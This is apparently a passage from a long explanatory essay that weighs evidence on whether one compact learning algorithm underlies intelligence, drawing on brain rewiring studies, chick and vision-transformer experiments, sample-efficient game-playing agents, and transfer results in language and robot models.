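The genome can also encode something that leads an animal to learn a skill, which takes less information than encoding the skill itself. A newborn that finds sweetness pleasant and pain unpleasant needs no inherited list of good and bad foods. Newly hatched chicks imprint on, or become attached to, a conspicuous object they see soon after hatching, usually their mother. The genome doesn't need to specify what she looks like, because the chick can see her. Sutskever's emotional value function would work in a similar way, by giving people a sense of how well they are doing without containing any solutions. Genes may even provide some early training. Waves of activity pass across an animal's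 retina before its eyes open, and *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) explores whether experience before birth could organise a general-purpose network.

Whether such a system is simple depends on how many signals and rules it needs. One reward signal and one growth rule would fit the compact hypothesis, but hundreds of them, each for a different purpose, would be closer to an ensemble, even if each had a short description. It is also unclear how any of them would help with mathematics or programming, which Sutskever's argument uses as examples of recent skills.

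### Does the cortex use one learning method?

Byrnes combines the genome argument with a claim about the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that supports perception, language and planning. He thinks the cortex and a few other regions learn from scratch, while the brainstem and hypothalamus provide innate reactions and don't learn in the same way. If all of the cortex uses the same learning method, the genome has to encode that method only once.

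In the best-known proposal of this kind, the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle suggested in 1978 that every area of the cortex performs the same basic operation, and that an area becomes visual or auditory because of what it connects to. The cortex does look broadly similar everywhere. Most areas have six layers, and neurons in narrow vertical columns connect with each other in similar ways.

Mriganka Sur and his colleagues tested this idea directly by operating on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the part of the brain that normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. Many neurons in the auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in visual cortex do, and they formed a similar though less orderly map. In 2000, the group reported that the ferrets also used the rerouted signals to see. The researchers had rewired only one side of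 the brain, and trained the animals to go to one spout for a light and to another for a sound. When a light then appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets went to the spout for light. Their vision through the rewired side was less sharp than normal.

Research on blind people supports the same conclusion. In 1996, Norihiro Sadato and his colleagues found that the visual cortex of people who had been blind from an early age became active when they read Braille. The following year, another group found that blind readers made more mistakes when magnetic pulses disrupted this region. In another report, a woman blind from birth lost the ability to read Braille after strokes damaged the visual areas on both sides of her brain, although she could still feel the dots. These findings suggest that the visual cortex contributes to Braille reading and doesn't merely become active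 alongside other areas.

In 2023, the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer challenged the usual interpretation of such findings. They examined ten well-known studies and concluded that the brain had used abilities present from birth rather than creating new functions in unrelated areas (MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, *Our brains are not able to rewire themselves*, 2023). The auditory cortex of deaf cats, for example, seemed to have switched to vision, but it began to process sound once the animals received cochlear implants, which send sound signals to the auditory nerve. On this view, a blind person's visual cortex may always have been able to handle fine spatial patterns, whether from the eyes or the fingertips.

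This critique weakens the claim that any piece of cortex can take over any job. It weakens Mountcastle's proposal less, because if every area performs the same general operation, we should expect areas to have a hidden capacity to process unfamiliar input. The two views differ more clearly about functions that have little to do with an area's normal one. For example, some brain-scanning studies have found that visual cortex in people born blind responds to the grammar and meaning of sentences. If it does essential work in understanding language, this would be hard to explain as a hidden visual skill. Makin and Krakauer don't think anyone has convincingly shown that this region gains a new ability.

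Specialised regions are the main evidence against a uniform cortex. One small area responds much more strongly to faces than to other objects, and it lies in roughly the same place in nearly everyone. Damage near it can leave people unable to recognise their own family by sight, while still recognising objects. But a specialised area in a predictable place needn't contain inherited knowledge. Skilled readers have an area that responds strongly to written words, in roughly the same place from one reader to the next, and writing is far too recent for evolution to have created a reading area. Its location may depend on links to both visual and language regions. The face area may also need experience to develop. In 2017, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and their colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces didn't develop the usual face areas.

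The cortex also varies in structure. The layer that receives most of the sensory input is thick in the main visual area and almost absent in the area that controls movement. These areas might use variations of one method or several different methods, and we can't determine which from anatomy. Even if the cortex were uniform, its common circuit wouldn't explain human ability by itself, because rats have a layered cortex too. People also depend on the hippocampus for new memories and on other structures for movement and motivation.

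The evidence suggests that the cortex uses one flexible type of circuit, which inherited connections and local adjustments prepare for different jobs. This moderately supports the compact hypothesis, because it makes a separate inherited mechanism for each subject unlikely. However, a flexible circuit could still use several learning rules, and none of these experiments measured how much data the circuit needs to learn.

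### Newborn chicks and vision models

To measure how much prior knowledge and inherited structure contribute to learning speed, researchers need a learner whose whole experience they can record. Chicks are suitable because they can walk and see soon after hatching and don't need a parent to survive. One biological objection is that birds don't have a layered cortex. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) reply that birds process what they sense with cells and circuits similar to those in a layered cortex, but arranged in clusters.

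In an experiment by Justin Wood, 35 chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in chambers with screens on two walls. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the chick's own object appeared on one screen, usually from an unfamiliar angle, and a new object appeared on the other. A chick passed a trial if it spent more time with its own object. The chicks recognised their object from all 11 unfamiliar ranges of view, even when the change of angle altered the image more than a change of object did.

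Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, built a virtual copy of the chamber, moved a camera around inside it, and recorded 80,000 images for each of the four conditions in which the chicks had lived. They used these images, without labels, to train vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. They trained the networks mainly to give similar internal descriptions to images less than a third of a second apart and different descriptions to other images. Since an object usually stays in view from one moment to the next, this encourages a network to treat different views of it as the same thing.

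In the main test, transformers of every size did as well as the chicks or better, though the smallest, with a single layer, scored lowest. Larger networks didn't need more images than smaller ones, although all of them improved with more. Convolutional networks did 7.3% better than the transformers, perhaps because their built-in assumptions about images helped. In the 2024 experiments, networks that used time as a guide also tended to succeed and fail at the same viewing angles as the chicks, which makes it more likely that the networks and chicks learn in similar ways.

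The comparison favours the machines in one respect. To test a network, the researchers froze it and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations, using labelled images of both objects. In the main test, the classifier learned from 11 of the 12 ranges of view and had to identify the objects in the twelfth. The chicks received no labels and saw only one range in their first week. The transformers still matched the chicks when the labelled images came from only one range. Without labels, a network scored significantly better than chance, but beating chance is a much lower standard than matching an animal.

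The amount of data is also hard to match. Pandey and colleagues cite an estimate that brains learn from about ten images a second. At that rate, the networks' 80,000 images amount to a little over two hours of viewing, while a newborn chick that is awake half the time would see about 430,000 images on its first day and 3 million in its first week. The networks therefore had far less data than the chicks. But they went through their images 100 times, which makes 8 million in total, more than twice what a chick would see in a week. Both differences are far smaller than the one between language models and children, where the models receive several hundred thousand times as much text. For this one skill, most of the apparent gap disappears when both learners have the same surroundings.

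*Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) tested whether networks could also learn to group new objects by shape, as chicks do after growing up with a single object. Before training, the transformers grouped objects by colour. After training on simulated views from the chick's chamber, they grouped them by shape. When the researchers restricted where the camera could move or look, so that it recorded the object from fewer positions, the transformers didn't develop a preference for shape. The variety of views mattered more than the number of objects, which may be why a chick can learn to group objects by shape after seeing only one.

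Not all of this came from visual experience. In a related experiment with video from head-mounted cameras, the researchers also altered the training images at random, changing the colours in 80% and removing colour from 20%. This makes colour a poor guide and so pushes a network towards shape. They found that a simulated human retina could replace such alterations. This fits the genome argument, since an inherited feature of the eye can influence what an animal learns without containing any knowledge of particular shapes.

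Chicks also fail when their experience is unsuitable. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that in three experiments, newborn chicks learned to recognise objects with ordinary surfaces, but not line drawings of the same objects. An inherited system that identified things by their outlines should have worked on the drawings too. Chicks do inherit some visual preferences, though. Even those that have never seen anything move tend to approach a pattern of dots that moves like a walking animal.

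These experiments are good evidence that a general learning method, with a few helpful assumptions about time and images, is enough to learn to recognise objects, an ability many psychologists had thought innate. They don't prove that chicks use that method, and evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to support object recognition. Whether the same is true of language or arithmetic is harder to test, because researchers can't raise a child in a chamber with a single object.

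## Can one learning algorithm master many tasks from scratch, and how fast?

Unlike a child, a game-playing program can start from nothing as often as researchers like, so they can test whether one learning method works on many tasks. Since 2017, researchers have extended such methods from board games to video games and simulated robots. In some video games, a program once needed weeks of real play to beat a person, and researchers have cut that to about two hours.

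### From given rules to learned ones

DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of three games, using the same network design and nearly the same settings. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the copies played 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go against themselves. The chess copy then won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network picked out the moves worth examining.

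AlphaZero needed the exact rules of each game. When it looked ahead, a simulator worked out the position after each imagined move, listed the legal replies and recognised when the game was over. Most real activities have no such simulator. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, largely removed this requirement with MuZero, which learns a world model of its own. The model has three parts, and MuZero trains them together:

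- **Representation:** turns what the program observes, such as recent screen images, into an internal state, which is a set of numbers.
- **Dynamics:** takes a state and a possible action, and predicts the next state and any immediate reward.
- **Prediction:** estimates from a state which actions look promising and how well the game will go.

MuZero can apply the dynamics part of its model repeatedly to follow a line of play without making moves in the real game. It doesn't have to predict the screen, so the model can leave out details that don't affect the score. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go, although it had no access to the rules during its search. It also set records across 57 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console.

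MuZero learned slowly, however. It used 20 billion frames of each Atari game, which is more than ten years of non-stop play at 60 frames a second.

### How a world model saves real play

A learner can use each experience once, to adjust its behaviour, and then discard it. A learner with a world model can get much more from the same experience:

1. It plays for a while and stores what it saw, what it did and what reward followed.
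2. It trains the model to predict these results.
3. It uses the model to improve its play, either by searching ahead before each move or by practising in imagination.
4. It returns to the real game, where its better play leads to new situations, and repeats the process.

The learner has to return to the real game because its model only reflects what it has encountered. Someone whose first chess games never include en passant, a rare pawn capture, won't imagine it until an opponent plays it. Errors also build up over a long imagined sequence. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it gets 15 steps in a row right 86% of the time, but at 95% per step this falls to 46%.

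The table shows how programs descended from MuZero came to need less real play. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) gives the usual formula for the scores, (agent − random) / (human − random), so random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. The top two rows cover 57 games, and the other rows cover a standard set of 26.

| Program | Real play per game | Mean score | Median score |
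|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 10.6 years | 4,999% | 2,041% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 39 days | 2,169% | 731% |
| MuZero | 2 hours | 56% | 23% |
| EfficientZero | 2 hours | 194% | 109% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2 hours | 243% | 129% |

MuZero Reanalyze repeats its search on old recordings of play with the latest network, which gives it better moves to learn from. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* introduced EfficientZero, which compares the state it predicted with the one it computes from what happened next. Every moment of play therefore provides feedback on the model, even when the score doesn't change.

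*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also changed how the program evaluates positions in old recordings. A recording from early in training shows the results of a weak player's decisions, so it is a poor guide to what a stronger player could achieve from the same position. EfficientZero V2 estimates this by using its current model to simulate play from that position. Early in training, when the model is still unreliable, the estimate relies more on the rewards actually received.

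### Two hours of Atari

The 26-game test is called Atari 100k because a program may make only 100,000 decisions in each game. Each action is repeated for four frames, so this amounts to about two hours of play. The explainer *EfficientZero* notes that the people who set the human scores had also practised for about two hours. However, they had a lifetime of experience, while the programs start with random weights. On the other hand, *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) notes that the games are deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same result. This makes them easier to model than a world with chance events.

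EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, and its results varied enormously.

| Game | Random play | Person | EfficientZero V2 | Relative to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 1,383% |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 1,244% |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 | 743% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 118% |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 3,035 | 1,887 | 62% |
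| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 | 29% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 5% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.1% |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0% |

The scores that Wang and colleagues list for individual games have a mean of 268% and a median of 123%, slightly different from the averages they state. Four games account for 58% of that mean. If we count every score above the human level as 100%, the mean falls to 66%. In the 11 games where the person did better, the program averaged only 20%. The program is therefore superhuman on average, but it plays many of the games badly.

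In nine of the games, the person beat all nine of the learning programs that Wang and colleagues compared. According to the LessWrong essay on the sample-efficiency gap, most of these games reward players only after a long sequence of actions, involve exploring large mazes, or require patient timing. The programs won comfortably mainly in games that require quick reactions and award points often. In Private Eye, the player is a detective who drives around a city looking for clues and returning stolen goods. Someone who understands this has a good idea of what to look for, but a program that starts with random actions hardly ever scores. A world model doesn't help at that stage, because it can't predict where the rewards are until the program has found some.

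Freeway shows that a program can fail for lack of one simple behavior. The player moves a chicken across a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) explains that a program moving at random will almost certainly never get across within the test's limit, though simply holding the joystick forward would score many times. The original EfficientZero scored 21.8 and a simpler program 26.7, but EfficientZero V2 scored 0. DyMoDreamer's designers made the program's choices far less random in this one game. This works, but it means that a person noticed the difficulty and did part of the learning.

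A more general remedy is to reward a program for reaching unfamiliar situations. The LessWrong essay cites Agent57, a DeepMind program that used such rewards and beat the human benchmark in all 57 Atari games. Agent57 needed tens of billions of frames, so its results show that these methods can eventually learn the hard games, but not that they can do so in two hours.

A program called BBF, which has no world model, also learned from little play, reaching a mean of 225% and a median of 92% with the same two hours. It learns intensively from stored play and periodically resets parts of its network so that it doesn't get stuck on what it learned early. Like BBF, newer world-model programs haven't overtaken EfficientZero V2's averages. DyMoDreamer, which doesn't search ahead, has a reported mean of 157% and a median of 71%. The hard games also remain difficult. *NASDAQ* (2026) reports that its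 program scored 1,183 points in the maze game Alien, compared with a human score of 7,128.

Wang and colleagues tested their program on 66 tasks, and it outperformed DreamerV3, a leading rival, on 50. Forty of the tasks came from 20 problems in controlling simulated bodies and machines, each of which the program attempted once using camera images and once using direct readings of position and movement. It averaged 726 out of 1,000 points with images and 723 with readings, though it had twice as much practice with images. One method can therefore handle different kinds of input, and also different kinds of action, from a joystick's few choices to the continuously variable force of a simulated leg.

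### Learning Minecraft in imagination

DreamerV3 uses its world model for practice and doesn't search before each move. *MuDreamer* (2024) describes the method. The program compresses each image into a short internal description and learns to predict how that description will change. An actor network chooses actions, and a critic network estimates how much reward will follow. Both learn from imagined sequences that start from moments in real play.

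*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 did well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Using the same settings is difficult partly because one game may award a single point where another awards thousands. DreamerV3 solves this by replacing large numbers with something close to their logarithms. A reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.9, so the difference in scale is much smaller.

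DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, with no human examples. In Minecraft, players gather materials and build tools in a large, randomly generated world, and they need a long chain of tools to mine a diamond. An experienced player can get one in about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 trained for 100 million steps, or 58 days of continuous play, and *TransDreamerV3* (2025) reports that DreamerV3 still solved the task only occasionally. Its designers also made the task easier by rewarding it at each of 12 stages on the way to a diamond and making blocks much quicker to break.

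Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings, without playing the game during training. Its designers trained a world model with 2 billion parameters on 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then let the program practise inside the model. It outperformed an earlier OpenAI program that had used 100 times as much data. It also did better than programs that copied the recorded players, so practising in the model taught it something that imitation didn't. The model still learned most of what it could about the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the players' key presses.

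This is a large saving, but Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people gathering materials and making tools rather than discovering how to play for itself. Markers in the data identified these events so that the program could learn to seek them. Even with this help, it got a diamond in fewer than one in a hundred attempts.

### Does imagined play count as experience?

The two hours in Atari 100k count only real play, not what a program does between real moves. EfficientZero's published settings specify 120,000 updates to its network, each using 256 stored steps, or about 31 million in total. Only 100,000 real steps were available, so the program reused each one about 300 times. Watching all 31 million at normal speed would take almost 600 hours, not including the imagined moves in the program's searches. According to *misc questions about efficientzero*, a discussion on LessWrong, one run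 took seven hours on four graphics cards.

Byrnes objects to treating such programs as fast learners when comparing them with people. If someone showed that only 100 of AlphaZero's 40 million games had to be real and the rest could have taken place "in its head", he says he would find that interesting but would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how AlphaZero works. He has compared EfficientZero to a person who learns the rules of chess in 15 minutes, then sits in a chair for 8,000 years playing against himself. He accepts that imagined practice is valuable when data are scarce and computation is plentiful.

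Others replied that only the result matters. They argued that real experience is often the hardest part to get, especially for a robot that can break, and that being unable to practise for thousands of years in one's head is a human weakness. They also questioned whether anyone knows how much people rehearse. The brain replays recent experiences during rest and sleep, and solutions sometimes come to mind after a person has stopped thinking about a problem. One commenter suggested that people may run many simulations unconsciously and far faster than real time, but Byrnes finds this implausible.

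The number of real steps limits how much a program can find out about a game, because imagined games can't reveal a rule that the model hasn't learned. Counting imagined practice as well shows how much work the program needs to turn that information into skill. EfficientZero V2's results show that two hours of play contain enough information to surpass a person in 15 of these games, and that a general method can extract it. They don't show that the program can do this with little imagined practice, which matters when comparing it with someone who learned mainly by playing.

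The distinction also affects which sense of "simple" the results support. These methods have short descriptions, but they need little real data because they use more computation instead. Seven hours on four graphics cards is not much computation, but an Atari game is a very simple environment. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion described EfficientZero as a very small network with a huge amount of search, and doubted that such search would scale well to more complex environments.

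### What the designers supplied

AlphaZero's designers described the board to it differently in each game. The network received 17 grids of numbers for Go, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi, and some of the chess grids recorded whether a player could still castle. MuZero was given the last eight positions in Go but the last 100 in chess, so that it could recognise draws. It ran 800 simulations before each move in board games and 50 in Atari. EfficientZero treated the loss of a life as the end of a game during training. In every case, people also chose the goal and provided a score that measured progress towards it.

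This is much less help than earlier programs had. Stockfish used hand-written measures of king safety and pawn structure, a book of openings and tables of solved endgames, none of which AlphaZero had. Replacing AlphaZero's carefully chosen way of describing moves with a plainer one worked almost as well in chess and shogi, though training was slightly slower. The success of such programs is good evidence that one fairly short method can learn many tasks, at least in simulations with clear scores and unlimited fresh starts. It counts against the claim that non-composite methods are always too slow or too narrow. It is much weaker evidence for the full compact hypothesis, which also covers the real world.

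It also leaves open the version of the ensemble hypothesis in which a general learner builds a specialist for each task, because every trained copy is such a specialist. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. A program that has learned 25 Atari games from scratch learns the 26th no faster.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* describes a single world model for many domains as a goal for later research. Training one network on several games has so far been difficult. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports that an earlier program, UniZero, got much worse when it learned several Atari games together, and uses separately trained copies as its target. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) comes close to that target. Its one network scores 110% across 26 games, compared with 114% for a program that learns each game separately.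 A shared network could still be valuable if it learned a 27th game faster than a new network would, but finding that out requires a test of transfer.

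## How much does training in one domain help in another?

Researchers can measure transfer by the improvement in performance after equal practice or by the data saved. Data saved is usually easier to compare across tests, because a gain of five percentage points may be easy on one test and very hard on another. Studies of language models have produced a formula for each measure.

### English as preparation for Python

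Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much data pre-training saves for networks learning to predict code in the programming language Python. Some networks started from scratch, and others had first trained on 24 billion characters of text, mostly English. For each pre-trained network, the researchers worked out how much extra Python a network of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. They called this the effective data transferred and found that, when Python was scarce, it followed

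effective data transferred = k · D^α · N^β.

D is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and N is the number of parameters. For English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. Take a network with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python:

1. 300,000^0.18 is about 9.7.
2. 40,000,000^0.38 is about 774.
3. 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 is about 142 million characters.

Pre-training was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the network received. The researchers read a figure of about 1,000 from their graph for the same case, so the formula is only a rough guide.

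The benefit grows more slowly than the amount of data from the target task. With ten times as much Python, the effective data transferred rises only to about 215 million characters, or 72 times the amount supplied. Making the network ten times as large multiplies the effective data transferred by 2.4, about the same increase as providing a hundred times as much Python.

These figures use the weak count, which leaves out the pre-training data. By the strong count, English was a poor substitute for code, since 24 billion characters of it helped only as much as 142 million characters of Python, or 0.6% as many. Replacing half the English with code in other programming languages made the effective data 3.8 times as large in this example. With almost no Python for fine-tuning, it would be 11 times as large, which is still less than Hernandez and colleagues had expected.

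Some of the apparent transfer could have come from Python hidden in the English text. The larger networks performed as though about 0.3% of their text had been Python, so the researchers added that much Python. If hidden Python had explained the result, this should have doubled the effective data. Instead, the effective data increased by a factor of 4.5, which suggests that most of the original benefit came from English.

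It is harder to determine what the networks carried over. Python programs contain English comments and function names, so a network could benefit just from knowing the English words. It could also have learned something more general, such as how to keep track of a name introduced many lines earlier. The first explanation fits the ensemble hypothesis and the second the compact one, but both would produce the same number of characters.

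### The transfer gap

The formula leaves out the amount of pre-training, so it can't predict what more of it would achieve. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used a formula that includes it:

L = (A·p^(−α) + G)·f^(−β) + E.

L is the loss on the target task, p is the number of pre-training steps and f is the amount of fine-tuning data. E is the floor, the loss that no amount of training can remove. As p grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks to zero, leaving G, the transfer gap, which is the disadvantage that more pre-training can't remove.

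Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, took versions of Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, saved at 15 points during pre-training and fine-tuned them on samples from five collections. The table's last column gives the predicted loss above the floor with unlimited pre-training and f = 1,000.

| Collection | G | β | E | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.570 | 0.123 | 0.538 | 1.10 |
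| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.126 | 1.367 | 0.55 |
| Emails from the company Enron | 0.595 | 0.159 | 1.373 | 0.20 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.059 | 1.758 | 0.11 |
| House cat genome | 0.548 | 0.228 | 2.677 | 0.11 |

For the encyclopedia, the excess loss is 2.570 × 1,000^(−0.123) = 2.570 × 0.428 = 1.10. This makes the model as uncertain as if it were choosing among three times as many equally likely tokens as it should. For the mathematics papers, the number of tokens is only about 12% higher than it should be.

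The encyclopedia consists of computer-generated biographies of people in an invented universe. Pre-training can teach a model how biographies are written, but real text contains no facts about these people. By the end of Pythia's pre-training, the first term in the brackets had already fallen to about 0.05, so further pre-training could remove only about 2% of the excess. This large gap doesn't favour either hypothesis, because even a perfect learner would have to be told invented facts. A more useful target would have unfamiliar rules and very little unfamiliar content.

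A small gap can also be misleading. Barnett expected a large gap for the cat genome, since DNA is nothing like English, but it was smaller than the gap for emails that were in Pythia's pre-training data. This is probably because of the high floor. A DNA sequence looks almost random to the model, so there is little to learn and so little that pre-training could fail to teach. Random digits would show a small gap for the same reason. The genome contains genes and other structure, but a model could hardly discover it from the study's tiny samples.

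Barnett says those samples contain 10 to 1,100 tokens, at most a couple of pages of text. All 750 training runs together used less than a millionth of the computation used to train Meta's Llama 3 70B. The runs tested only one size of model, although Barnett suspects that larger models have smaller gaps. The formula also fails for a model that has barely begun pre-training. With p and f both equal to 1, it predicts a loss of 288 on the encyclopedia, while a model that guessed at random among 50,000 tokens would score about 10.8. The gaps are therefore useful for comparing these five collections, but they don't reliably measure how far apart any two subjects are.

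### From one language to another

Human languages provide many more pairs to compare. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments and estimated transfer in both directions between each pair of 38 languages. They trained one model on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. They then trained another on equal amounts of the target and a partner language, and counted the tokens it needed to match the first model's loss.

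If the partner language contributes nothing, the second model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, and the score is 0. The score is +0.5 if the model needs only 63 billion tokens, and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion because the partner language has slowed learning. The researchers measured 80 language pairs this way and estimated the others from related results.

Training on one of a group of related languages, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, helped with the others. English was among the five best partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. But the average transfer score was negative, at −0.23 for pairs that share a writing system and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Urdu and Pashto had significant negative transfer with all the other languages. Except among closely related languages, the fact that one language helped another didn't imply that the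 reverse was true.

A shared script mattered more than a shared language family. The researchers suggest this is because languages with the same script can share fragments of words. This result fits the ensemble hypothesis, since the benefit depends on shared content. A learner that had learned the common principles of grammar should have been less affected by the script.

Training one model on many languages saves some data. According to a fitted formula, a model that learns four times as many languages equally well needs only 2.74 times as much text, or 32% less per language. But the model must also be 1.4 times as large, so training takes 3.8 times as much computation, nearly as much as training four separate models. The benefit is still predictable. In *ShapleyLaw* (2026), a measure of the total transfer from a mixture of languages accounts for at least 98.5% of the variation in a model's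 loss on each of four languages.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Companies also use reinforcement learning to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, especially in mathematics and coding. If this training strengthens a general ability to reason, the models should get better at other subjects too. Studies have found conflicting evidence on whether they do.

*Breaking Barriers* (2025) found transfer between mathematics and code in both directions. Models trained on mathematics gained 2.18 percentage points in mathematics and 4.77 in code, while models trained on code gained 9.49 points in code and 15.44 in mathematics. In subjects that depend on knowledge, models trained on mathematics, code or both lost 0.27 points on average. These figures are observational, so other differences between the models may explain part of the pattern. In particular, the larger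 mathematics gain among models trained on code would be odd if it came from the training alone.

*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics improves puzzle-solving but often makes coding worse. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) instead reports slight gains in coding and worse results on logic puzzles in larger models.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but not everything else.

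The researchers then compared how Qwen solved 240 questions before and after training on mathematics, with 16 attempts at each question. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the original model used three approaches, while the trained model used a single approach all 16 times. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that the original model hadn't used on the same question. Some of these approaches may have been new, but the original model might also have used them if given more than 16 attempts.

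Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly changes which approaches a model tends to use. On this view, training on mathematics helps with another task if the approach it makes more common also works there, and hurts if the task needs an approach it has made rare. As an example of help, Qwen's single-attempt success rate on a puzzle called BoxNet rose from 3.8% to 9.9% after training on mathematics. Because models start with different tendencies, the same training can help one and harm another.

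The mathematical version of this explanation assumes that a model has a fixed library of strategies, so it can't be evidence that reasoning consists of such a library. The difference between Qwen and Gemma is independent evidence, because it is hard to explain if practice in mathematics improves a single reasoning ability that both models use for everything. But both models are small by current standards, and they were trained for only 200 steps. The benefits of longer training on a wider range of problems might transfer more widely.

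Training the models to copy 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model did more damage. Gemma got worse on every test outside mathematics. Qwen's results were mixed, with gains on some tests of knowledge and planning. The solutions may have suited Qwen better because they came from a model of the same family.

### From one body to another

*VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) reports nearly complete transfer between two robot arms performing the same tasks. A model trained with a six-jointed arm succeeded in 63.9% of attempts with that arm and 62.2% with a seven-jointed arm. Transfer was easier because the model specified where the gripper should go, so it never had to learn how the joints of either arm move.

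Transfer gets harder as robots differ more. The survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) says that current methods struggle when the new robot is very different from those in the training data, as a dexterous hand is from a simple gripper. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) reports negative transfer among walking robots. Training on pooled data helped several four-legged robots, which had supplied most of the data, but made two-legged robots perform much worse. On average, the robots did worse than with separate training. The harm appeared only when the pooled data included many poor attempts at walking.

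*Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) cites work on walking robots in which training on more kinds of body led to broader generalisation than training on more data from the same bodies.

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether broad training changes what a robot can learn next. They recorded 14 hours of people doing household tasks while wearing cameras, and used the recordings to fine-tune a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. Each set of recordings showed something missing from the robot's own data. For example, the robot's data covered putting eggs into cartons, but only the human recordings showed how to sort the eggs by colour.

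| Task | Robot data only | With human recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy a spice rack in an unfamiliar home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidy a dresser in an unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| Clear a table with unfamiliar objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sort eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The researchers repeated the experiment with models pre-trained on less varied data. The human recordings didn't help when pre-training covered none or a quarter of the available combinations of places and tasks. They helped a lot when it covered three-quarters or more, and adding data from other types of robot increased the benefit. On the dresser task, the recordings may have worsened the performance of the models with less varied pre-training.

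The egg task distinguishes how skilled a model is from how fast it learns. Broader pre-training did little for a model fine-tuned only on robot data, because it had never been taught to sort. But broader pre-training made the model much better at learning to sort from the human recordings. The LessWrong essay on compactness predicted this pattern for a general learner that builds specialists as it needs them.

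Kareer and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of recorded human and robot movements. Without robot pre-training, these were completely separate, but they overlapped more as pre-training became more varied. Baxter's theory relies on this kind of shared representation. However, the researchers had already converted human hand movements into the format used for the robot's grippers, and four household tasks can't show how far the effect extends.

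### General models against specialised ones

When there is little data for a task, a broadly trained model often beats one built for that task. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of RT-1-X, a model trained on pooled data from many robots. RT-1-X outperformed the original method in four of five settings with little data, but where data were plentiful, it did no better than RT-1 models trained for one robot.

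Language models show a similar pattern. In the Python experiments, pre-training harmed the smallest networks once they had plenty of code. These networks never performed as well as ones trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a network of that size could normally use well. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification and compare it to an athlete having to unlearn bad habits. In experiments by Longpre and colleagues, models fine-tuned from a multilingual model were better at first, but models trained from scratch on one language overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens. The researchers had no clear explanation, and the crossover point may depend on how the multilingual model was trained.

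Training in one domain can hurt performance in another even if it teaches principles that apply everywhere, because a learner with a single general method still has limited room for facts. A million-parameter network that has to store English will have less room for Python. Longpre and colleagues found that the penalty for adding languages was smaller in larger models. Negative transfer is therefore only weak evidence against the compact hypothesis when it occurs in small networks, but it would be stronger evidence if it persisted in very large ones.

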